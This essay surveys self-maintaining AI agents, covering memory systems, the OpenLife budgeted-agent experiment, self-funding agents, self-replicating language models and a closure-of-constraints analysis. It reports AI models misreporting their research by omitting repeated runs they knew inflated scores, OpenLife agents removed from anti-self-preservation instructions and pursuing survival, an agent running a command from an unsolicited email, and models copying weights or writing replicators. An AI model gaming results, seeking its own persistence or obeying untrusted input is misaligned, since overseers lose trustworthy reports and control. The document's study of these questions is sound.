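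Here cᵢ is what happened and tᵢ is when. A language model adds keywords Kᵢ, tags Gᵢ and a short description Xᵢ. A smaller network converts the text into a vector eᵢ, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Lᵢ lists the other notes to which this one links. The system then does three things with its notes:

1. **Linking.** It compares the new note n with each older note j by computing s = (eₙ · eⱼ)/(|eₙ||eⱼ|), which is higher the closer the vectors are in direction. It gives the k most similar notes to the model, which decides which of them to link.
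2. **Revising.** The model rereads those similar notes in the light of the new one and may rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags. The rewritten note replaces the old one.
3. **Reading back.** When a question arrives, the system finds the k notes most similar to it, usually ten, and puts them into the prompt.

In the released code, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), one model call writes the note and another does both the linking and revising. Finding notes later takes no model call. The revising step changes the stored memory, so in June the model may read descriptions that it rewrote in April.

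Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM on questions about long conversations of up to 35 sessions. On questions that required combining several sessions, GPT-4o mini scored 45.9 out of 100 with A-MEM and 18.4 with the whole conversation in its prompt. A-MEM also gave the model less text to process, about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) per question instead of 16,900. However, the model was better at recognising questions that had no answer when it had the whole conversation, scoring 69.2 compared with 50.0 with A-MEM.

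The token counts cover answering a question but leave out the calls that write and revise the notes. Memory systems often look better than they are when the tokens used to maintain the memory aren't counted. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites work by Hajimiri and colleagues on web-browsing agents, in which memory modules rarely beat a plain agent that could use the same total number of tokens.

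An agent that manages its own memory can also fail to record what it will need later. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a file for long-term notes and asked it to set its own tasks. Sometimes it finished a task without recording that it had done so, or recorded the result but not the task, and then set itself the same task in the next run. When a user suggested more original tasks, the agent adjusted in the next run, but it didn't save the suggestion, so the effect soon disappeared. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

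### OpenLife's memory and identity files

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) combined persistent memory with a budget. In spring 2026 they began running agents that had no assigned task but could use the internet, message people and each other, and spend money on their own model calls. An agent that used up its budget counted as dead, although a person could restart it from its files. They eventually ran six agents, and the published account covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June.

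The first agent, which later took the name sami, started on 27 March. According to *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026), its instructions were "Live freely" and it had $600, meant to last thirty days. It has since published many posts about itself, which are useful as a record but are also a language model's account of its own situation.

OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that connects a language model to messaging channels and tools. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals, so it can act without first receiving a message. Each time the agent wakes, the scaffold inserts several text files into the prompt.

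Masumori and colleagues added a three-layer memory. The bottom layer is a graph of short statements connected by typed links, such as "caused" or "came before". OpenLife uses a language model to determine whether two statements are related, in what way and how strongly, whereas many memory graphs strengthen a link whenever two items occur together. The model can therefore connect a paper's submission with its later rejection even if the two statements share few words. Background programs keep reweighting and pruning the links. After about ten weeks, the main connected part of sami's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. It formed 28 clusters, one of which a model labelled "Monetization Dead Ends".

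The middle layer contains patterns that the system extracts from the graph, such as pairs of actions and outcomes. The top layer consists mainly of files that the agent writes for itself. POLICY describes how to act, while SOUL and IDENTITY describe how the agent sees itself. A background program has the model assess recent actions in words rather than with a numerical score. Another proposes changes to POLICY when the same lesson recurs across several episodes. The agent can adopt or ignore these changes. Masumori and colleagues have not yet measured how much this improves behaviour.

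These files enter the prompt each time the agent wakes, so what it writes in one session affects how it acts in the next, including how it rewrites the files. Masumori and colleagues call this a "limited but operational self-reconstructive loop". It is the part of OpenLife that most resembles self-maintenance, because the agent keeps replacing the text that guides it.

They also ran a small test of whether the graph helps an agent find information. A model answered twelve questions about sami's 82 memory files, and a second model rated the answers for relevance from 0 to 3 without being told which method had produced each one. Answers using the graph averaged 2.53, and answers using a keyword index of the whole memory averaged 2.36. Twelve questions are too few to establish that the graph gave better answers. The graph used far fewer tokens, 721 per question against 20,226 for the index,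 and the index needs more tokens as the memory grows.

Memory could also protect the agents. One of them, liv, accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards the agents began recording how much to trust each contact. They shared warnings about a fraudulent job marketplace and set up a scheme to vouch for one another by signing digital fingerprints of each other's memory.

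### The budget runs out

An agent also pays each time it rereads its memory. At first sami's heartbeat was set to five minutes, and the agent woke dozens of times a night, found nothing to do and went back to sleep. *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) reports that this used 85% of its budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. After the change, sami chose its name and rewrote SOUL as a message to "the next self who wakes up". Waking was still expensive. On its fourth day, sami counted 14 sessions at $0.73 each, which together came to about half of what it could afford to spend in a day.

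None of the agents earned enough to continue before its $600 ran out. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues gave each agent $15 a day, which they called a basic income. Running out was then much less serious because, according to samiopenlife in *What $15 a Day Buys You*, the agent stopped only until the budget reset at seven the next morning. In the same post, samiopenlife acknowledges that "The budget isn't mine."

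Masumori and colleagues blame the failure partly on the agents, which were not yet good at sustained work of their own choosing. They also blame websites, which often require a phone number or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software) before anyone can open an account or get paid. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, reports that one publishing site banned sami's account, another site suspended sami's account, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected every bid.

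In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. Masumori and colleagues describe this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned. In its posts, the agent also mentions earning $50 earlier for building a bot for a client, which the researchers may have left out because it was commissioned work. The posts are less reliable about costs. The agent gives the daily budget as $15 in one post and $30 in another three weeks later, while the researchers report $15 throughout that period.

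Sales continued slowly. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports that one reader bought each of the first three volumes. *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* (samiopenlife) puts the total by 13 August at eleven sales and $55, which would pay for less than four days at $15 a day. According to the same post, the agent wrote the fourth volume, but Masumori set up the files, the payment processing and the online shop, none of which the agent could do from inside a session.

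Throughout the experiment, people helped by creating accounts, repairing failures and making software changes that the agents requested. A seventh agent, kei, applied code changes under human supervision, and the researchers could halt any agent. They consider this help part of their method because they wanted to learn what such agents need by building it as the need arose. Because of this help, twelve weeks of operation is not evidence that the agents could have kept themselves running for that long.

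### Did the agents become individuals?

Masumori and colleagues also measured whether the agents grew apart. They took the text that each agent produced without an incoming message and converted it into vectors. For each piece of text, let a be its average distance from other text by the same agent, and b its average distance from text by the agent whose output is closest to it. The silhouette score is

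(b − a)/max(a, b),

which is near 1 when each agent's output forms its own tight cluster and near 0 when the clusters overlap. The average score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. In the agents' conversations with each other it stayed near zero, because they wrote about similar things in a similar way.

The score mostly reflects what the agents wrote about, so it does not measure personality. Memory alone could produce this kind of separation. An agent that rereads notes about music will probably write more about music and save more notes about it. One of the six agents, uro, composed over a thousand pieces. The agents also ran on different models: two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used a version of Gemma 4. This may have contributed to the separation, but a fixed difference between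 models does not by itself explain why the score rose.

The agents also became more active without prompting. Masumori and colleagues counted a message on Discord, the chat service the agents shared, as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes. Almost all messages were reactions at first, but most were spontaneous by the end.

But the researchers had changed the prompt in the meantime. OpenClaw's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals. It instructed the agent not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents reread. Spontaneous activity rose steeply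 after these changes.

Masumori and colleagues say that the new prompt plausibly drove much of the rise and that they cannot separate its effect from genuine emergence. They made other changes at the same time, and the agents could find out that they were part of an artificial life experiment. A prompt written by a person and the SOUL file both reach the model as text it reads before acting. An agent that talks about surviving may therefore be following its own notes, its makers' instructions, or both.

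### Memory without a budget

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) is a useful comparison because its agents had memory but no task and no need to earn. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt included "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agents could write, read, search and delete entries in a store of notes and send messages to a human operator, but could not act on anything else. They also received the full history of their earlier cycles, so they didn't rely on the notes alone.

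The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | Designing a search algorithm inspired by ants |
| Running experiments on itself | 4 | Predicting its own next action |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Comparing its identity to jazz improvisation |

What the agents chose to do depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. In one of the self-experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro stored a description of itself and predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading the description.

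None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. The contrast with OpenLife suggests that memory and free time are not enough to make models pursue their own survival, at least the models of 2025. But this is weak evidence about what they would do with more opportunity, because Szeider's agents had few means of prolonging their existence, their runs were short, and nothing in the set-up made survival a concern. OpenLife differed in all these respects and also used different models and a different prompt, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the budget.

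Szeider also switched models at the end of each run and asked the new model, which inherited the previous model's history, to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10. Grok 4 gave an average rating of 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after those of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's rating rose much less, from 1.0 to 3.7. Inherited text can thus change what a model reports about itself, but how much depends on the model reading it. Szeider does not treat the ratings as evidence of consciousness.

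### Agents that pay their own way

An agent funds itself if it earns at least what it costs to run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where E[R] is the expected revenue over some period. The costs are, in order, model calls, outside tools, server time and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. For sami, revenue from books between mid-June and mid-August was $55. Sixty days at $15 would cost $900, so the books covered about 6% of the allowance.

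Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that covers its costs can still stop if its server shuts down or it loses access to an account. They wrote in April 2026 that evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods was still limited. One agent they cite published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which shows that an agent can bring in money but not that it can do so reliably or at a profit.

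Some of OpenLife's researchers had tried a simpler form of self-funding several years earlier. The agents in Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024), *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a shared ledger maintained by many computers). They contain no language model. Each contract draws a branching figure from its own "genome" and sells it as a digital collectible. When it has earned enough Ether, the currency that pays for computation on Ethereum, it makes a copy of itself with mutations, so contracts whose figures people like make more copies. By the time the paper was written, there were 225 agents on a test network.

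An Ethereum contract cannot start a transaction. Somebody outside has to call it, so these agents pay callers slightly more than the call costs. The caller doesn't control what the agent does, but the agent can't act without one. An agent can also pay for a child. To save money, each child is a small contract that stores a genome and relies on a single shared contract for drawing, selling and copying, using code that neither parent nor child makes.

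Later projects put language models in this position. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a review of language-model collectives as artificial life, describes Spore.fun, where agents operate through social media and blockchain markets. The agents face selection by what outsiders will pay for and notice, rather than by a benchmark. The review also reports an argument from a related framework, Sovereign Agents, that an agent's autonomy depends on its infrastructure as well as its model's abilities.

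In February 2026, a project called Conway released a template for an agent called an Automaton. The agent uses a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the dollar) to rent Linux machines and buy model calls without a person opening an account. It checks its balance at regular intervals, spends less when funds are low, for instance by switching to a cheaper model, and stops running when the balance reaches zero. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reported that nobody had yet verified whether the service worked at any meaningful scale. It also reported Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's objection that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI.

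*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat, describes using the service to run for more than 230 hours on a rented Linux machine that the agent paid for in stablecoin. Paying for a server shows that an agent can spend money, but to be self-funding it must also have earned that money. The length of a run doesn't show whether it did.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) presents a very small neural network, with 416 weights, whose identity and history a blockchain checks at each step. An extension deducts a "metabolic cost" from the agent's account on every cycle, and the blockchain stops the agent if it lacks funds. Suzuki describes this as a constraint on consumption only, because the agent must spend to continue but the design gives it no way to earn. The host computer also had to resume the run twice during a 2.36-day test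 of the core system.

Payment statistics do not show how many agents support themselves either. Software can pay for data, services or computing through x402, a widely used protocol that has recorded hundreds of millions of payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this total does not measure adoption. An intermediary covers the transaction fee, so inflating the count costs almost nothing, and the public record does not show whether a person or an agent controls a payment. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 20,922 registered identities that published services for agents to use, but only 445 active wallets linked to such services.

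Current models can do much better when the business opportunity is ready-made. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated online business, all starting with the same funds. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished with 1,264 times as much as the worst, Qwen3.5-Plus, and ten of the ninety runs ended in insolvency, including some by strong models. In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues similarly observed that a model that handles an assigned task competently is much weaker at finding tasks that would help it persist. AI safety researchers also test whether agents could acquire computing resources without authorisation.

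### Procuring and producing

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure, describes agents as capable of "self-maintenance" when they rent computing with their earnings. The term is reasonable if it means that an agent pays for its own computing, but closure of constraints requires the agent's parts to help make or repair one another.

An agent procures a resource when it chooses, requests or buys it, and produces a resource when its own parts shape the process that makes or repairs it. The OpenLife agents do both. When the agent sami revises its POLICY file, its existing files influence the revision, so sami helps produce the text that will guide it later. When sami's budget pays for a call to Claude, the payment allows the model to run but doesn't help make the model or the server. Anthropic trained the model before sami existed, and sami's payments don't change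 it.

The money is fuel rather than a constraint, because each call uses up part of the balance. The rule that stops an agent when its balance reaches zero acts as a constraint, but the researchers wrote that rule and the agents do not maintain it. Organisms also get much of what they need from outside, so buying something is not in itself a failure of closure, but it is a mistake to count what an agent buys as something it made.

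Masumori and colleagues call OpenLife's memory and policy mechanisms partial steps towards closure, and do not claim that it achieves closure or autopoiesis. Higher earnings would not change that assessment much. If sami's books earned $15 a day, the researchers could end the allowance and the agent would fund itself, but the same companies would still make its model and hardware.

Commissioned work is harder to classify. OpenLife's developer program builds a missing tool when it can, and the agent then counts as producing that tool. Otherwise the program asks a person, and its request influences what the person builds, though the person supplies most of the design and all of the labour. If an agent wrote a complete design and a factory followed it exactly, the design would constrain how the factory made the part, much as messenger RNA constrains how a cell makes an enzyme. The agent could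 then be both buying the part and helping to produce it. The server time and model calls that these agents bought were standard services that other customers could buy in the same form.

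## Can language models produce the models they run on?

An agent's abilities come mostly from its weights, and nearly all the agents described so far got theirs from an AI company. Dalek's offspring, for example, inherit their scaffold code but still call a remote model. A language model could contribute to making weights by copying the file that stores them, writing text for its own further training, or helping to train a new model.

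### Copying and updating weights

A language model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the file that stores them can copy it and start a second instance. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, credits Pan and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2024. The copy works as well as the original, but copying adds nothing to the weights, which earlier training had already set.

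Zweiger, Pari and colleagues give the model more to do in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), which describes a system called SEAL. When new data arrive, the model writes a "self-edit", SE, which consists of training examples and settings for the training. Supervised fine-tuning, a standard form of further training on examples, then changes the weights from θ to θ′:

θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE).

The updated model's test score is the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write self-edits that raise the score.

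The self-edit shapes the fine-tuning and does not change during it, so it is a constraint on the process that produces the new weights. The old weights constrained the writing of the self-edit. The new weights therefore depend on the old ones through the self-edit, and also replace them.

However, the model writes only a small part of what determines its weights. It starts from weights that somebody else trained, and the researchers supply the tasks and the scoring. The follow-up study *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold. But both SEAL and the follow-up let the model choose only data and settings, while people set the procedure that turns these into new weights.

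### A program that trains a model to repeat it

Hintze asked whether a language model could produce a complete new model, which could then do the same. The experiments began with a very small model that learns only to emit one program, 1,791 bytes long. Hintze calls this program the genome. Like the description in von Neumann's machine, the genome has two uses, as instructions to follow and as text to pass on:

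1. **Development.** A surrounding system, which Hintze calls the "box", runs the genome as Python code. The code writes a second program, which builds a network of 1,185,409 weights and trains it on the text of the genome for up to 5,000 steps.
2. **Expression.** The box gives the trained network the prompt "Let there be life!" and records its output, one byte at a time. This output is the offspring's genome, and the box develops it in the same way.

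The parent's weights never pass to the offspring. Each generation starts with an untrained network and learns the genome again.

Copying errors arise during expression. The network gives each possible next byte v a score z_v, and the box picks a byte at random with probability

p(v) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w/τ),

where the sum runs over all the possible next bytes w, and τ, the "temperature", is fixed at 1. A network that has memorised the genome well gives almost all the probability to the correct byte, but over 1,791 bytes it still sometimes slips.

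Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes from each model. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. All the others contained errors that stopped them from reproducing. In one, the model saved its offspring under a misspelled name, so the box could not find it.

To see whether offspring could inherit a harmless error, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one offspring, "ever" in a comment became "evs.". All 20 of its children carried the change, and so did all 20 children of one of them.

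The replicators could also improve through selection. In a population experiment, each model received the same computing budget B. It spent C on its own training and the rest on offspring at a cost of R each, so it produced

k = max(0, ⌊(B − C)/R⌋)

offspring, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The budget was 40 trillion operations, and each offspring cost 1 trillion. Hintze started with a deliberately poor replicator, which needed 15.6 trillion operations for training and could therefore produce 24 offspring, of which only about 5.5% would be exact copies. After 16 generations, the average rate of exact copying had risen to 92%.

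An earlier version of the experiment rewarded fast replication instead. A mutant that barely trained its network replicated so fast that it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Another version avoided retraining by passing on the weights themselves, with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated. In twelve others, a mutation turned the instruction that alters the weights into a comment, so the models copied themselves exactly from then on and could no longer evolve.

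### What the replicators needed from outside

The box runs the genome and the training program, prompts the trained network and samples its output. It applies the same rules to every genome without inspecting or editing it, so the parent's output determines both how the offspring learns and what it learns. The box also blocks network access and keeps each model out of the others' folders, which prevents an offspring from copying its parent's weights. Hintze compares the box to a virus-infected cell, which supplies the machinery for making more viruses, and argues that no organism builds itself without outside help.

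The models did not invent their own method of replication. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome and the code for the box, and ran every experiment. Hintze wrote the prompts, reviewed the code and checked the results.

Hintze then gave nine flagship models a description of the box and asked each for a genome. Five wrote a working genome whose offspring could also reproduce. Two failed in five rounds of attempts, one was unavailable, and a content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5 itself. Two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) also succeeded. The models that can write a replicator are far larger than the models these replicators produce. The smaller of the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B, has 27 billion weights, more than 20,000 times as many as the network that the first genome trains.

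### Teaching a larger model

A genome of a few thousand bytes cannot hold the knowledge in a useful language model. Hintze therefore tested whether a model could teach its offspring, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest pre-trained models available, with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. Repeating that training would take on the order of 10²³ operations, more than Hintze could run.

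The genome for this experiment wrote two programs. One collected text that the parent generated without being given a topic or question. The other built a child network with the same design as the parent but random weights, and trained it to match the probabilities that the parent assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. The child also trained on the genome at intervals. Qwen3-0.6B is too small to write such a genome, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to emit one.

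The child learned to reproduce the genome much sooner than it acquired its parent's knowledge. From about one billion training tokens onward, most of the genomes it produced worked, and many were exact copies. A genome from a child trained on only 800 million tokens also ran successfully and trained a grandchild, though Hintze measured only the first generation's abilities.

To measure how much ability the child kept, Hintze used seven standard tests and calculated

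recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance),

averaged over the tests. A recovery of 0 means that the child is guessing, and 1 means that it matches its parent. After two billion tokens, the largest amount tested, recovery was about a third.

More training would help, but it is unclear how much. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 0.41, although a straight line fits the data about equally well. The child did worst on text least like what its parent wrote unprompted, and it kept more of the facts that the parent predicted most confidently. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

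Producing the child with two billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre chip that rents for $100 to $200 over that period, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child with ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that 100 of them would occupy one consumer card for about four and a half years. A hobbyist can therefore afford to copy one small model, but the copy is poor, and evolving a population of good copies is not yet practical.

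### How much do models contribute to their successors?

The large AI companies have far more computing power, and they use their models for engineering and research. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and then 75%, with human developers reviewing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

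AI can write most of a project's code without running the project. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes inside Google DeepMind as of September. But only 11.9% of requests to merge a change into the shared code needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the model repeatedly or rewrote central parts. The three-round threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since three short replies count the same as a day of supervision, but the figures still show that people were closely involved in most changes.

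Google DeepMind's model safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reached a similar conclusion in October. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and said that humans remained involved even as some components became automated. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Such help is compatible with the report's finding that humans remained involved. But the article also credits self-improvement for a faster release schedule, which is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant acceleration.

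In its full sense, recursive self-improvement means an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June that this had not happened yet. The company's figures for what its models do are high but hard to compare. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (The Decoder) reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a much lower share for Claude, 26 percent, when measured by the work it leads. These figures could both be accurate, because a model can make many small decisions within a project that a person chose and leads.

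OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out Luna's post-training from a fairly loose prompt. Post-training is the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. OpenAI says its researchers also use Sol to debug training systems and run experiments.

Inventing a better training method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a post-training problem, a strong existing method to beat, and 3,000 hours each on graphics processors. Neither model had seen the technique that people had recently used to solve the problem, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

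Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It made training much slower, and at similar running times its gain was only 15% of SDPO's. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look better by luck, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

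Newer models that had probably seen SDPO in training did better but still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. The test covers only one invention, so it cannot show how often models would succeed on other problems. But a company that relied on such write-ups would have to check them carefully, which would limit how much research it could hand over to models.

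People also decide when a company may use a new model to build the next one. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that the US Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a breakthrough model to build its successor.

### Successors, offspring and replacement parts

Suppose Claude writes the training code for a new model. The code constrains the training, so the new weights depend partly on Claude's. But the new weights don't repair or replace Claude's, which would be the same if the training had failed. In Maturana and Varela's terms, the work is allopoietic, because its product is something other than the system that did it. This would still be true if Claude did all the work without human help.

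Hintze suggests that language models come close to the autopoietic definition of life, since they already write code and training data for language models. But the model that writes the data and the model that learns from them are usually different individuals. Hintze's experiments demonstrate Darwinian evolution, which requires reproduction, inheritance and selection but not closure. A mule maintains its own body for decades but almost never reproduces, whereas a virus can reproduce in great numbers but relies on the cells it infects to build the copies.

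A line of descent is not a closed set of constraints either. In a set made up of the weights of three generations, W₁, W₂ and W₃, and the genomes that connect them, W₂ depends on W₁ and W₃ depends on W₂. But W₁ depends on no other member of the set, and no other member depends on W₃, so the set is not closed. Adding more generations would not close it, because the line would still have a first and a last generation.

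A cell's new ribosomes work alongside the old ones and make proteins that maintain the whole cell, including its older parts, whereas Hintze's parent and child models do nothing for each other after the child has its genome. This difference answers a possible objection that a cell is a chain of molecules too, since its ribosomes also make new ribosomes rather than themselves.

A lineage can also keep reproducing while losing its founder's traits. In one of Hintze's experiments, a model carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, the lineage was still reproducing, but 26 of the lines containing those facts had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. In a note to AI readers, Hintze warns that a model's evolving descendants "would, after enough generations, no longer be you".

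The weights could instead be a replaceable part of a longer-lived agent. If an agent such as sami trained new weights and then ran on them, keeping its memory and scaffold, it would have helped to produce one of its own parts. SEAL does this on a small scale, because the updated model replaces the old one. Sol, by contrast, trained a separate model, Luna, and does not run on it.

An agent that repeatedly replaced its weights would also need each new set to be good enough to train the next. If every replacement recovered only a third of the previous model's abilities, as in Hintze's teaching experiment, the agent would soon be unable to train another.

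## Which parts of an agent depend on one another, and where does the loop break?

An agent that could train its own replacement weights would still run on chips it did not make. To see how much of an agent maintains itself, we can list its parts and apply the definition of closure to them. Montévil and Mossio wrote that definition for organisms, and the application to AI agents is ours. The time scales are rough estimates.

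The example combines features of several real agents. It rents a server and pays for calls to a company's model, whose weights it cannot change. It rewrites its memory files, as OpenLife's agents do, and edits its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do.

### Sorting the parts

The parts of an agent that may depend on one another are the scaffold, the memory, the weights, the runtime (the operating system and other software that runs the scaffold's code), the hardware, the power supply and the account balance.

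A constraint must affect a process without being changed by it. The scaffold is a constraint because it determines what text reaches the model during a session, while its own code normally stays the same. A memory file is also a constraint until the agent rewrites it. The weights determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply, and calls to the model don't alter them. The runtime directs the execution of code, and the chips direct electric current, without being used up.

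Electricity is not a constraint, because the computer uses it up, but the cables and transformers that deliver it are. Money is also used up, so it is not a constraint either, even if a daily allowance replaces it. Montévil and Mossio specify that replenishing what a process consumes is not enough to make it a constraint.

They treat ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, as a special case. A reaction that takes energy from ATP consumes it, but the ATP is restored over the whole transfer of energy from sugar to that reaction, so it counts as a constraint on the transfer. An account balance might similarly count as a constraint over a full cycle of earning and spending, but it still would not shape how anyone makes or repairs a server.

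| Part | What it constrains | What produces it | Who repairs or replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | What the model reads in a session (minutes to hours) | The agent, every few hours or days | The agent; the host preserves the stored copy |
| Scaffold | Which text and tools the model receives (minutes to hours) | People at first, then the agent, every few days or weeks | The agent, or people if it no longer runs |
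| Weights | How the model chooses each token (milliseconds) | An AI company's training run, over weeks or months | The company, which releases a new model every few months |
| Runtime | How the code executes (microseconds) | Outside programmers | Outside programmers, every few weeks; the agent may install their updates |
| Hardware | Electric currents (nanoseconds) | Chip and server factories | Data-centre staff, every few years |
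| Power equipment | The delivery of electricity (continuously) | Manufacturers and utilities | Utility and data-centre staff, over decades |
| Account balance | Nothing, because the agent spends it | Customers or a sponsor | Whoever tops it up, perhaps daily |

### A loop of two parts

When the agent rewrites a memory file, the scaffold determines what the model reads first and where the new text goes. The scaffold does not change during the rewrite, so the memory depends on the scaffold.

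The agent's notes also influence how it edits the scaffold. For example, a note that a tool fails on large files may lead the model to rewrite the tool so that it reads them in pieces. The notes stay the same during the edit, so the scaffold depends on the memory. Both dependences are plausibly direct, because nothing changes the new file's wording after the model call.

The scaffold and memory therefore depend on each other and help produce each other. The pair cannot split into two closed sets, because a closed set needs at least two members. So the pair meets the bare definition of closure.

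It also has the mix of fast and slow dependence that closure involves. Suppose rewriting the memory takes time t_M and editing the scaffold takes a longer time t_S. The faster process produces the memory, which constrains how the scaffold is edited, and the slower process produces the scaffold, which constrains how the memory is rewritten.

The loop doesn't extend to the weights, because the scaffold and memory depend on them but don't help produce them. The scaffold and memory also depend on hardware and power equipment that they don't help produce. The runtime is a partial exception, since outsiders normally write it but an agent might install or even write changes to it.

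*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) describes a related property called semantic closure. A cell has it because its genes help build the machinery that reads them. The paper lists self-produced interpreters among the things that current AI may lack. The example agent has no such interpreter, because its files do nothing to build the model that reads them. Hintze's replicators came closer, because their genome contained the instructions for training the network that would write out the genome.

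If the example agent could also replace its own weights, the loop would break at the hardware instead.

Montévil and Mossio also propose a measure of degrees of closure, designed for organisms that rely on one another. K(V) is the number of dependences inside a volume V that belong to a closed network. As V expands to take in a cell, K rises until V reaches the cell's edge, then levels off. One can expand V around an agent in the same way by adding parts. With only the scaffold and memory inside, K is 2. Adding the weights, hardware and power equipment leaves K at 2, because those parts contribute to the loop without depending on it.

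### Two scripts that rewrite each other

Much simpler software also seems to qualify as organizationally closed. A programmer can write two short scripts that take turns every hour writing out each other's full text. Each script stays the same while it produces the other, so the two appear to form a closed set. They involve no language model, and few people would call them autonomous.

The philosopher Justin Garson has made a similar complaint about closure theories in biology. Rider's *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* describes Garson's example of a gas leak that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak therefore helps itself persist, but persisting is not its function.

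One reply is that the gas leak is only a cycle. Mossio and Moreno compare such cases to billiard balls that rebound forever on a frictionless table, where the motion does nothing to make or maintain the balls. This is a fair answer to the gas leak but not to the scripts, which do write each other.

By the definition of dependence, B depends on A only if the relevant aspects of B "would not appear without" the process that A constrains. If A overwrites B every hour with identical text, B would have been on the disk anyway, so the rewriting does not create a dependence.

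A programmer could get around this by adding a timer that deletes each script unless the other has recently rewritten it. Each script would then need the other, and closure would again take a few lines of code. But the scripts would need repair only because somebody added the timer, whereas enzymes wear out on their own.

### Do the parts wear out?

An agent's files are more durable than a cell's enzymes. Montévil and Mossio contrast organisms with rocks and computers, whose components stay intact after disassembly. An agent switched off for a year could restart with the same scaffold and memory.

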